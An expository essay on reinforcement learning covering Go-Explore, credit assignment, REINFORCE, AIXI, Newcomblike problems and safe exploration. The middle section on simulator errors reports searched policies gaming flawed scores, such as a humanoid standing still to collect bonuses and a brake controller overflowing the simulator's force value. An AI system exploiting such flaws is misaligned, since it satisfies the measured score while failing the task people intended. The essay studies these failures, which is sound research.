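Go-Explore caused a similar argument. The program keeps an archive of places it has reached in a game, with a saved copy of the simulator's state for each. It picks a place and reloads the saved state, so it never has to find its way back through a difficult level. It then explores from there at random and adds any new places to the archive. A second phase trains a neural network to imitate the best routes while the game adds random disturbances.

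This works very well for *Montezuma's Revenge*, where evolution strategies and several other methods scored zero. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports an average of 43,763 points, almost four times the previous best. When the researchers also programmed in some knowledge of the game, such as how to recognize the current room, the average rose to 666,474. The best version reached about 18 million.

When the team announced its first results in 2018, critics objected that Go-Explore had solved a different problem from the other programs. Those programs had to play from the beginning each time, and many had faced random disturbances throughout training. Go-Explore could reload any position in a deterministic game. The objection applies less to the 2019 scores, because the finished network had to play with sticky actions and a random delay at the start. *Go-Explore* acknowledges that part of the training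 still took place without this randomness.

In a later version, *First return, then explore* (2020), the same team trained a network to return to a chosen place by playing, without reloading a saved state. This takes longer because the program has to perform every action on the way. It still outperformed earlier methods and human players on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall* when given programmed knowledge of both games. Its success therefore did not depend entirely on saved states, but it still required restarting the game after losing. This puts the problem in the second row of the table of access levels rather than the first.

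### How errors win

The Brute exploited a real property of the games. A search can also exploit a simulator's errors, and it will tend to do so even if they are random.

Suppose an engineer uses a simulator to compare 1,000 policies that would all perform equally well on a real robot. The simulator overrates some and underrates others, and its errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. If the engineer picks the policy with the highest score, they pick the one the simulator overrates most. With 1,000 policies, that score is on average about 3.2 points too high. With ten policies it would be about 1.5 points too high, and with a million about 4.9.

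In practice, policies also differ in quality. If their true quality varies as much as the errors do, the winner's score will be about 4.6 above the average, and only half of that lead will come from better quality. The search will still have found a much better policy than one picked at random, but that policy will perform worse than its score.

More runs reduce only the errors that come from chance, such as where the robot slips. If the simulator gives the floor too much grip, a policy that relies on the extra grip will do well in every run. The only way to find this error is to compare the simulator with something else.

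An evolution strategy can make the problem worse than the calculation suggests. The 1,000 policies in the example are fixed, and the winner happens to benefit from an error. In an evolution strategy, if changing the weights in some direction lets a robot exploit an error more, the update formula will move the weights further in that direction each round.

The score itself can also be flawed. In four of the MuJoCo tasks that Mania and colleagues used, the robot receives a bonus at every step until it falls. The humanoid's bonus is 5 points, so it can collect nearly 5,000 points in 1,000 steps by standing still. The search often found policies that did this, because a robot learning to walk falls early at first and loses the remaining bonuses. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training and added it back when they measured the results.

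They also warned that one algorithm may appear better than another in simulation because it exploits peculiarities of the simulator. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Benjamin Recht, one of the three, thought that the MuJoCo tasks were more about taking advantage of the simulator's approximations than about learning reasonable ways to walk.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, includes a particularly clear case. In the 1990s, Robert Feldt was evolving programs to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands while keeping the force on the aircraft low. Some programs earned perfect scores almost at once by applying a force too large for the simulator to store as a number. The number overflowed, and the simulator recorded a force of zero. A real force that large would have destroyed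 the aircraft and killed the pilot.

Learned simulators have many more errors to exploit. In *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to predict what would happen next in a game where the player dodges monsters' fireballs. They used an evolution strategy to train a player entirely inside this network's predictions. The player learned movements that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the learned model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player choosing random actions.

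Ha and Schmidhuber fixed this by making the model's predictions more random, which made the tricks unreliable and the imaginary game harder than the real one. At the best setting, the player survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. Increasing the randomness further made the results in the real game worse again.

### Randomizing the simulator

Robotics researchers use the same idea on a larger scale. In domain randomization, they vary the simulator's properties from one episode to the next instead of trying to build one perfect simulator. One simulated floor may be slippery and the next rough, and the robot may have slightly heavier legs, weaker motors or slower sensors. A gait that depends on a precise amount of friction will fail in most episodes, so its average score will be low.

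In the earlier calculation, suppose the engineer instead scores each of the 1,000 policies in 100 versions of the simulator, and the errors in different versions are unrelated. The standard deviation of the average error falls from 1 to 0.1, and the winner looks only about 0.3 points better than it is. But if half of the variance comes from a mistake that all the versions share, such as treating a soft carpet as a hard surface, the winner still looks about 2.3 points better than it is, because varying the friction between versions does not correct that mistake.

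The engineer must also choose how widely to vary each property. If the range is too narrow, it may not include the real robot's values. If it is too wide, a fixed policy may have to take short, careful steps everywhere because it must also cope with ice. A policy that responds to what it has observed can take short steps only when it detects ice.

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Younggyo Seo, Carmelo Sferrazza and colleagues trained walking policies for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in simulations with varied physical properties, rough ground and random pushes. Training took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and the policies then worked on the real robots. The researchers used reinforcement-learning methods with value functions rather than an evolution strategy, but the simulator played the same role. Falls during training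 happened in simulation, and the trained policy only had to work on a real floor that resembled at least some of the simulated ones.

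## Learning to act without a fitness function

A robot that learns alone on a hillside has no fitness function, because its policy keeps changing while it collects rewards. Demski asked in *The Credit Assignment Problem* how such a learner can improve.

He defined credit assignment as turning feedback into improvements to a strategy made of interacting parts, such as rules, employees or the weights of a neural network. A learner with a single history may take the critical action at time 12 and receive the payoff at time 32, with nothing to show that this action mattered more than the ones in between. Even if it could connect the payoff to that action, it would not know what the other actions would have earned.

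### Paying single rules or judging whole sets

Demski traced the problem back to classifier systems, which John Holland began to study in the 1970s. A classifier system is a program made of many small rules, and Holland wanted it to learn while it was running. In an early design, a rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it, which did the same in turn. This scheme, the bucket brigade, was vulnerable to parasites. Suppose a useful rule in a walking robot moves the left foot forward whenever the trunk leans. Another rule could accumulate money by activating that one, without helping the robot walk.

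Some researchers responded by no longer rewarding individual rules. Instead, they evolved complete sets of rules and selected among them by overall performance. This became known as the "Pittsburgh style", and Holland's approach as the "Michigan style". The Pittsburgh researchers also abandoned Holland's aim of learning on the spot, since they had to test each set separately. Demski compared the Michigan style to a company that promotes and fires its employees, and the Pittsburgh style to customers who choose between companies. He imagined that arguments between the two camps would have sounded much like his own with Ofer.

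In his view, two later inventions made the debate obsolete. Backpropagation does the bucket brigade's job properly, by calculating how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error. But it needs an error or a score to start from, and a learner with one history has no score for its policy, so Q-learning supplies a substitute.

### Learned values

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future return from taking action a in state s. When the agent takes the action, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates that one estimate:

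Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)).

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning, γ is the discount rate, and the maximum covers all actions a′ available in s′.

Suppose all estimates start at zero and the only reward in a long sequence comes with the action at time 32. On the first pass through the sequence, the agent raises only its estimate for that action. On the second, the action at time 31 leads to a state that now has a positive value, so its estimate rises too. The estimate for the action at time 12 first rises on the 21st pass. From then on, the agent can compare that action with the alternatives in the same state without waiting for the reward.

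The agent therefore has to return to the same states and recognize them, and Q-learning assumes that it observes the state fully. If the robot cannot sense wear in its ankle, it keeps a single estimate for a long stride, even though long strides are dangerous only when the ankle is worn.

Actor-critic methods divide the work in two. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function V. After every step, the program computes

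δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s).

It then makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative, and moves V(s) slightly in the same direction. Suppose the robot is in a posture with an estimated value of 10. It takes a long stride, earns 1 point and ends up in a wobbly posture with an estimated value of 7. With γ = 0.9, δ = 1 + 6.3 − 10 = −2.7. The robot becomes less likely to take a long stride from the first posture, even though the reward was positive and it has not fallen.

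The critic's estimates provide the comparison missing from the robot's experience, but they can be wrong. Baxter and Bartlett (2011) pointed out in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* that an agent that switches to the actions with the highest estimated values may make its policy worse. Its performance can drop by as much as the largest error in the estimates.

Actor-critic methods count as model-free, but Demski thought the critic was still somewhat like a model, since it learns to make predictions, even if only of the return.

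### Rewarding everything that came before

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, does without value estimates. The agent finishes an episode with return G and then makes every action it took more likely, in proportion to G:

θ ← θ + α · G · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T).

The policy has weights θ, and gₜ is the gradient of the log probability of the action at time t with respect to θ. Moving θ a small step in the direction of gₜ makes that action more likely.

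This seems to reward bad actions along with good ones. Demski compared it with a company that has earned 100,000 and does not know whether its chief executive deserves the credit. Paying the executive a fixed fraction of the earnings still creates the right incentive.

A single choice shows why. Suppose action A earns 3 and action B earns 5. The policy has one adjustable number, the probability p of choosing A, which is currently 0.5. The gradient is 1/p = 2 after A and −1/(1 − p) = −2 after B. When the agent picks A, the update pushes p up by 3 × 2 = 6 units, which is the wrong direction. When it picks B, the update pushes p down by 5 × 2 = 10 units. The average push is −2, exactly the slope of the expected reward, 3p + 5(1 − p). The agent follows the slope without finding out what the other action would have earned each time, but it has to face the same choice many times.

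Williams also noted that each action needs credit only for the rewards that come after it, because it cannot have caused earlier ones. The method still assumes that episodes end. If a history never ends, G is never complete and the update never happens.

A variant replaces the end of the episode with credit that fades. The agent keeps a running total z, called an eligibility trace, and after each action and reward it computes

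z ← β · z + gₜ and θ ← θ + α · rₜ · z,

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, an action that leads directly to a reward gets full credit for it, an action 10 steps earlier gets 35 per cent, and an action 20 steps earlier gets 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

If the robot can choose between 1 point now and 5 points in 20 steps, then with β = 0.9 the delayed reward adds only 5 × 0.12 ≈ 0.6 points to the credit for the better choice, so learning favours the worse one. With β = 0.99, the delayed reward adds 5 × 0.82 ≈ 4.1 points, and learning favours the better choice. But the higher β also gives each action credit for many more rewards that it had nothing to do with, which makes the updates noisier. Estimates of the increase in noise vary. *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) gives a formula under which raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the variance by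 100, while the formula in *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (2025) implies a factor of 10.

### Whether learning to act needs a predictive part

Demski made a more general claim, which he called intuitive and conjectural. To learn anything, a system needs a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. In learning to predict, the outcome provides that direction. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 70 per cent and it rains, she knows that 80 per cent would have been better, without having to try it. If an agent takes a short stride and earns 3 points, that result doesn't show whether a long stride would have earned more. Demski called this difference the gradient gap. He concluded that learning to act takes two parts, one that learns to predict and another that uses the predictions to improve the policy.

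He was unhappy with this conclusion. The predictive part has to aim only at accuracy, because if practical success influenced it, parasites could corrupt it as they had corrupted the bucket brigade. But an agent with limited computing power also has to decide what is worth predicting, which is a practical matter. He also connected the conclusion to his conjecture that no learning system rewards full agency. If learning to act always required a model, and models always led to some form of myopia, the conjecture would follow. He did not consider this highly probable.

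Demski acknowledged that evolution was an exception, since reproductive success shows directly which genomes did better. A commenter objected that evolution also lacks information about which of an animal's actions deserve credit, yet it worked well enough. Demski replied that evolution gets a separate result for each of many genomes. This is as if an agent could perform several actions at every step and see the result of each. An animal cannot learn from such results during its lifetime, because they arrive through its death.

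The commenter's other example was REINFORCE, which learns to act without any predictive part. Demski objected that it depends on episodes. The commenter then described the variant with fading credit, but doubted that anyone could prove anything interesting about it. Demski at first regarded the fading as a crude, built-in model in which actions mainly affect the rewards that come soon after them, but then he reconsidered. Actions that precede an unavoidable punishment get undeserved blame, but they get undeserved credit on other occasions, and these errors should cancel in the long run. He proposed treating the fading as a preference for early rewards instead of an assumption about the world. He conceded that, on that view, REINFORCE was "a plausible counterexample" to his claim, although it might depend on the environment being ergodic.

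The counterexample holds up well, but it needed more proof than the commenter thought. Baxter and Bartlett had already analysed an agent that keeps its policy fixed for a long stretch of one unbroken history and averages r · z. They proved that this average converges to an approximation of the gradient of the average reward per step. They mainly assumed that, under every policy, how often the agent visits each state in the long run doesn't depend on where it starts. The approximation is good if 1/(1 − β) is longer than the mixing time, which is roughly how long an earlier state keeps affecting later ones. With β = 0.9, this means a mixing time of less than about ten steps.

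Demski's proposed interpretation is less convincing. In an endless history, an agent that discounts the future at every moment counts each reward in full when it arrives, with weight β from the step before, with weight β² from the step before that, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − β) for every reward, so the agent ranks policies exactly as it would without discounting. A preference for early rewards therefore cannot explain why a smaller β leads to different behaviour. *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* describes the discount as an assumption that recent actions are more likely to have produced a reward, which is close to Demski's initial view.

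The preference interpretation also fails for a common update in episodic learning that discounts the rewards following each action but gives later actions in an episode as much weight as earlier ones. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) proved that this update need not be the gradient of any function. In one of their examples, an agent makes two choices in a row, and a single parameter sets the probability of action 1 in both. In the first choice, action 1 earns 1 point and action 2 loses 1. In the second, action 1 initially earns 4 points less than action 2, but its total is 98 points, while action 2's is −98.

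With a discount rate of 0, the update uses only the immediate rewards, which favour action 1 by 2 points in the first choice and action 2 by 4 points in the second. The agent drifts towards action 2 in both and ends with −99 points when it could have had 99. Even the first reward, the only one that counts at this discount rate, is the worst possible. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) therefore treats the update as a biased approximation of the gradient of the undiscounted return.

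### What competent agents have to know

Another argument for prediction concerns the agent that learning produces. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered a maintenance robot instructed to repair a machine or, failing that, to find an engineer. A competent robot will try the repair if that is more likely to succeed, so its choice reveals something about the probabilities. By giving the robot many such either-or goals and recording its choices, an observer can work out how likely each action is to lead to each state.

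If P is one of these probabilities, the observer's error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate relative to an optimal agent. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. The theorem covers agents that see the full state, never choose at random and stay within the failure rate on every goal.

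*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes all three conditions. Its agents may act randomly and see only part of the state, and they need to do well only on average over a set of tests. In each test, the agent bets on whether an event will happen if the agent carries out a given series of actions. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8. The right bet succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the wrong one 20 per cent, so an agent that picks the wrong bet with probability w succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6w. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is 0.6w/0.8 = 0.75w. An agent with a regret of at most 3 per cent on this test therefore makes the wrong bet at most 4 per cent of the time.

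The same reasoning applies to memory. Suppose a robot tries a door at one end of a corridor and then goes to the other end. If the door opened, it will open again with probability 0.8, and if it was stuck, it will open with probability 0.2. The robot's view is the same in both cases, so a robot that doesn't remember what happened must bet the same way on whether the door will open next time. Its average regret is 37.5 per cent whatever it bets. A robot with lower average regret must therefore have stored some information about whether the door opened.

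Nayebi's theorems assume a finite environment whose rules do not change. For fully observed environments, he also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other. The tests must include enough clearly likely events and enough clearly unlikely ones, since otherwise an agent could do well by always making the same bet. He also found several limits. An agent that only pursues goals one step ahead needs no accurate model, as Richens and colleagues had also shown. Simple bets reveal whether the agent considers an event more likely than not, but distinguishing a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9 takes bets at several different odds. Even exact probabilities for every action do not determine what another action would have led to on a particular past occasion.

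These theorems do not settle the argument between Demski and the commenter. They imply that an agent competent at many prediction-dependent tasks contains predictive information, however that information was acquired. Demski claimed that the learning process needs a predictive part to improve the policy. REINFORCE could in principle produce a policy that contains a good model of the environment without training anything to predict. An agent that learned a single task, such as walking down one hillside, might not contain a model of much else.

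These tests also differ from the situation of an agent that lives through only one history. Nayebi and Richens et al. both give the agent an explicit goal and examine its choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that observes only its own trajectory and isn't told which task or environment it is in, so whatever it knows about the world must be in its memory.

### Searching a model and living in the world

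An agent with a model can create the score it is missing by searching possible actions, as a chess program searches possible moves. If the robot comes to a stream with stepping stones, it can try a thousand routes in its model and take the first step of the best one. It crosses the real stream only once, but after each step it can correct the model with what it observed and search again.

The robot may not know which model is right. A Bayesian agent gives every environment it considers possible a prior probability, then updates these probabilities as it makes observations. It can also work out beforehand how each possible observation would change its beliefs. If its beliefs count as part of the state, what it learns from an action is one of that action's consequences, so it can plan for learning as it plans for any other consequence. Theorists call a problem in this form a Bayes-adaptive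 decision process.

Take a gambling machine on which arm A always pays 0.6 coins. Arm B pays either 1 coin every time or nothing every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. With one pull left, A is the better choice, because B pays 0.5 on average. With ten pulls left, the agent can try B once and then stay with whichever arm is better. Its expected winnings are

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 9 × 0.6) = 7.7 coins,

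compared with 6 for pulling A every time. The agent experiments because the plan with the experiment is worth more. It needs neither random actions nor a bonus for uncertainty.

A prior also gives every policy a score. If environment i has prior probability wᵢ, and policy π has an expected return of Vᵢ(π) in it, the score is

J(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + …

A policy's average score across the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by its prior, is a fitness function. It covers policies that respond to everything the agent has seen so far, so with unlimited computing power the agent could rank all possible ways of learning and acting before it starts. A prior can therefore turn control into selection, much as a simulator can. But the agent acts in only one of those environments, and the policy with the best average may do badly there. With the two locked doors, an agent that gives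 the left door a 90 per cent chance of hiding the reward will choose that door, and will miss the reward if it is behind the right one.

The search also grows very quickly. With only two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible histories of 20 steps.

### AIXI and its model-free relatives

Marcus Hutter took this idea to its limit in 2000 with AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers every computable environment. Simpler environments, meaning those that a shorter program can generate, get more weight. Ten extra bits in the shortest such program reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. Given its history so far, AIXI takes the action that is best on average over these weighted environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, although AIXI does not earn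 the highest reward in every environment.

AIXI is uncomputable, and it depends heavily on its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from a certain policy. Suppose that this policy earns 0.5 points per step, another would earn 1, and the agent assigns a 60 per cent probability to the punishment. Departing then has an expected value of at most 0.4 points per step, so the agent stays with the policy and never sees evidence that the punishment does not exist. Demski complained that the policies AIXI learns have little to recommend them except that they are optimal according to its own beliefs.

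Demski wanted a model-free counterpart to AIXI but was not satisfied with the candidates he found. Optimal Direct Policy Search tries out computable policies for longer and longer periods, and spends a growing share of its time on the best one so far. Demski thought it far less intelligent than AIXI and noted that it still divides experience into episodes. He preferred a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the agent modifies its own policy and undoes the changes if its average reward falls below its lifetime average. Undoing changes restores an earlier version of the agent without resetting the world, so the design doesn't require episodes. But if rewards steadily decline for reasons outside the agent's control, every change looks like a failure, and the agent can't learn.

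*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) comes closer to what Demski wanted. Its agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It uses a weighted mixture of predictors to estimate the return over the next H steps for each action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally takes one at random. An H-step return is not known until H rewards have arrived, so each predictor learns from returns spaced at least H steps apart.

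Kim and Lee proved that, with the right settings, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin ε of the best possible value in every environment of a given class. For ε = 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.9, the settings in their theorem allow at most one random action per 1,000 steps on average. The best possible value is measured from the agent's present situation, so a past decision that permanently ruled out better options does not count against it.

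Kim and Lee's main assumption is a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture already contains a correct predictor of the agent's returns. This is hard to satisfy because the returns depend on the agent's actions, which depend on the mixture. Their solution uses a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. Demski had wanted to avoid assuming a grain of truth. AIQI also predicts its own returns, so it has a predictive part in the same sense that he thought actor-critic methods do.

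### When the environment responds to the policy

All these methods compare actions by their consequences, but sometimes other people respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style it is using, so they treat it the same every day, and the careful days may well turn out better. But if many such cars are on the road and everyone knows they are careful, drivers will start to cut them off, an effect that the car's experiments do not measure.

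The name "Newcomblike" comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take one closed box or take it together with an open box that contains a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the open one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy, and the agent plays repeatedly. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 5 + 10p. The expected reward of the whole policy is

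p · 10p + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

Always taking one box earns 10 per round, and always taking both earns 5. But at every value of p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A Q-learner that keeps exploring will learn this difference and take both boxes more often, which lowers the value of both actions. More experience does not help, because its estimates of what each action earns under its current policy are already correct.

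Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the values of actions, keep exploring and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one whose chosen actions are all best given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. A learner that stopped exploring early might keep taking one box, because it would never find out that taking both earns more.

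The policy may also never settle. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to whichever of two cities he expects the agent to choose. The best policy is to pick a city by tossing a coin. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for occasional random exploration, cannot settle on this policy because it always favours one city. Learners that choose more randomly when the estimated values are close can do better. In a variant where the best policy is to choose one city two-thirds of the time, such a learner reliably found that policy in simulations if its randomness decreased slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even this kind of learner almost surely never settles.

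REINFORCE would fail in Newcomb's problem too. Its average estimate of the slope of the expected reward with respect to p is 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5, while the true slope is +5. Baxter and Bartlett's general formula has an extra term for rewards that depend directly on the policy, but an agent that sees only its actions and rewards cannot calculate it. An evolution strategy gets the slope right because it compares whole policies. If it tests p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, the expected rewards are 8 and 7, so the slope is (8 − 7) / 0.2 = +5.

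This works only if the predictor responds to each policy during its test. If a manufacturer switches its cars to a bolder style for one afternoon, other drivers will still treat them as timid. To score the bolder style properly, the manufacturer would have to keep it until other drivers adjusted, and those drivers would still remember it when the next test began.

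## Irreversible actions and histories that never repeat

If other drivers forgot within a week how a manufacturer's cars used to behave, the manufacturer could use the timid style for one year and the bolder style for the next, and the first year would distort only about one week of the second. An ergodic environment lets an agent test policies in the same way, because no mistake is permanent and the effects of earlier behaviour wear off. The agent has to wait for those effects to fade, whereas a reset would remove them immediately.

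If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the effects of the past fade within τ steps, the average reward in a test of L steps differs from the policy's long-run average by at most about τ/L, apart from chance. With τ = 100 and L = 10,000, the difference is at most about 0.01. To keep this error small, each test has to be much longer than τ, and the agent has to go through every test.

### A search that relies on repetition

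Optimal Direct Policy Search, the model-free method that Demski compared unfavourably with AIXI, learns only through repetition. In *Optimal Direct Policy Search*, Glasmachers and Schmidhuber listed all computable policies and had a program work through the list in rounds. In each round, the program tests more policies than before, gives each more computing time and averages its score over more episodes. It then follows the best policy for an even longer stretch. They proved that the average score approaches the best that any computable policy can achieve.

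They tried a simplified version in an environment with 49 states, where the agent observed only a 0 or a 1 at each step and its actions had the opposite of their usual effect 30 per cent of the time. The best policy entered the search in round 13, but the program did not identify it reliably until about round 20. Before that, the program averaged each policy's score over too few episodes, so a policy often got the highest score by chance.

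In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski objected that the search works only if the effects of the agent's actions on the environment eventually disappear. The method assumes more than this, because its tests get longer by adding episodes, and each episode must end by itself, in a time with finite mean and variance under every policy. The next episode then begins from a starting state. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber compared this requirement to the usual assumption of ergodicity, but it comes close to assuming that the environment can be reset.

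Demski allowed that the real world might be ergodic in principle, but he thought its mixing time was so long that the universe would reach heat death first. By the estimate above, a useful test would have to last even longer than the mixing time.

### The longest way back

"Ergodic" often has a stricter meaning in the literature, namely that every policy eventually reaches every state. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, needed only that some policy leads from any state to any other. They measured how hard it is to get around by the diameter, D. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second fastest on average. The diameter is the longest of these average times:

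D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

Their algorithm, UCRL2, learns in one unbroken history. It considers every model of the environment that fits its observations, picks the one that promises the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for that model. It makes a new plan whenever it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. If the best policy earns ρ* per step on average, the regret after T steps is Tρ* minus the rewards collected. With probability at least 1 − δ, this is at most

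34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

In an environment with 20 states, four actions and a diameter of 10, with δ set to 0.05, the bound is larger than T for about the first 4.7 billion steps. It guarantees nothing until then, since no learner can lose more than one point per step. A robot taking fifty steps a second would need about three years to get that far. After a trillion steps, the bound limits the average loss to 0.075 per step. UCRL2 may do much better than this in practice, but Jaksch and colleagues also proved that in some environments every learner's expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), so some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable.

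Suppose the two doors from the earlier example are stuck instead of locked, and each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε. Getting out takes 1/ε attempts on average, so the diameter is at least 1/ε. With ε = 0.001, the diameter is at least 1,000, a hundred times that in the last calculation, so the bound would take more than 10,000 times as long to become informative. With ε = 0, the diameter is infinite, and the formula gives no finite bound on the loss.

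An agent can still learn some tasks when the diameter is infinite. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an agent that has to reach a particular goal, and obtains a similar bound in which D is the average time the fastest policy takes to reach the goal from the worst starting state. For D to be finite, a robot delivering a parcel must be able to reach the customer from every state, but it doesn't have to be able to return the parcel to the van.

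A diameter can also be infinite because a good state is out of reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example in which the best long-run average reward is 1 per step if a certain transition has any positive probability ε, and ½ if ε is zero. An agent that gives up on the transition too soon may lose ½ per step forever, but if ε is zero, every further attempt is wasted. Without prior knowledge, no efficient learner can keep its regret to a multiple of the logarithm of T, the number of steps, when the diameter is infinite. In the experiments, the regret of an algorithm without such knowledge grew with √T. For a million steps, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

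### Agents that have to try everything

Since no learner can guarantee the right choice between two locked doors, theorists have looked for weaker guarantees. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether an agent could eventually do as well as possible from wherever it is. They called an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment of a class. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average shortfall over time shrink to zero.

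Neither definition includes a penalty for opportunities the agent has already destroyed. As Lattimore and Hutter pointed out, an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" becomes optimal on arrival, because no policy could do better from there. They thought this was probably unavoidable for learning in non-ergodic environments.

Even so, they proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment, for any computable way of discounting. Suppose that going up gives a reward of ½ and going down gives none. With a discount rate of 0.99, a run of 29 steps down lowers the agent's value at the start of the run from 0.5 to about 0.37. The agent has to stop making such runs at some point, or its value will never settle at the optimum. But a second environment could be identical up to that point and then let 29 consecutive steps down unlock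 a reward of 1 for every later step down. The agent would never discover this reward, although unlocking it would be worth about 0.75.

An agent can get around this by exploring at random. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores less and less often but never stops for good. It can expect to explore about 14 times in its first million steps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this idea to build Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. They proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, as long as it does not become ever more farsighted. The result does not require states to recur, which they noted matters for a chatbot because a conversation never returns to the same state.

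A year later, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed that an agent guaranteed to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent able to do much in the real world would normally also be able to destroy itself.

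The proof resembles the argument about going down. Suppose the agent has tried something a hundred times and then stops. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in it the 101st attempt leads to the highest possible reward forever. An agent whose guarantee covers all computable environments can't ignore this one, so it has to try again, and the same reasoning applies after any number of attempts. If one of the things it keeps trying has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 1 in 23,000.

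The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches the maximum, since an agent that had found one could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues added that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including Inq, would try everything even without this assumption.

The theorem gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed, and it applies only to agents with a guarantee for an enormous range of environments. An engineer who rules out worlds in which jumping off a roof is eventually rewarded can build a robot that never tries it. But then the robot's safety depends on the engineer's assumption, and the robot has no guarantee in the worlds the engineer ruled out.

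### A prior, caution or a mentor

A Bayesian agent can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of ½, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to action 1 never giving a reward, and ¼ to it giving one from the start. With a discount rate of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the beginning and then acting on the result is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

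Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it never pays rises to 102/103, or about 99 per cent. Another attempt is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

so the agent settles for ½. If action 1 starts paying at step 200, the agent will miss it. AIXI can stop exploring for the same reason, which is why it is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues thought this was reasonable behaviour, given what happens to agents that never stop.

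Another approach is to allow only actions that will probably let the agent return to its current state. But the small risks add up. If each action has a 99.9 per cent chance of being reversible, the chance that a thousand of them all are is only about 37 per cent. A stricter rule can prevent the agent from achieving anything, since an agent that refuses every irreversible step will never go through either of the locked doors.

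An agent can also leave exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, a Bayesian agent that hands over control when it expects to learn from what the mentor does. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control shrinks to zero. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on 6.7 per cent of its steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

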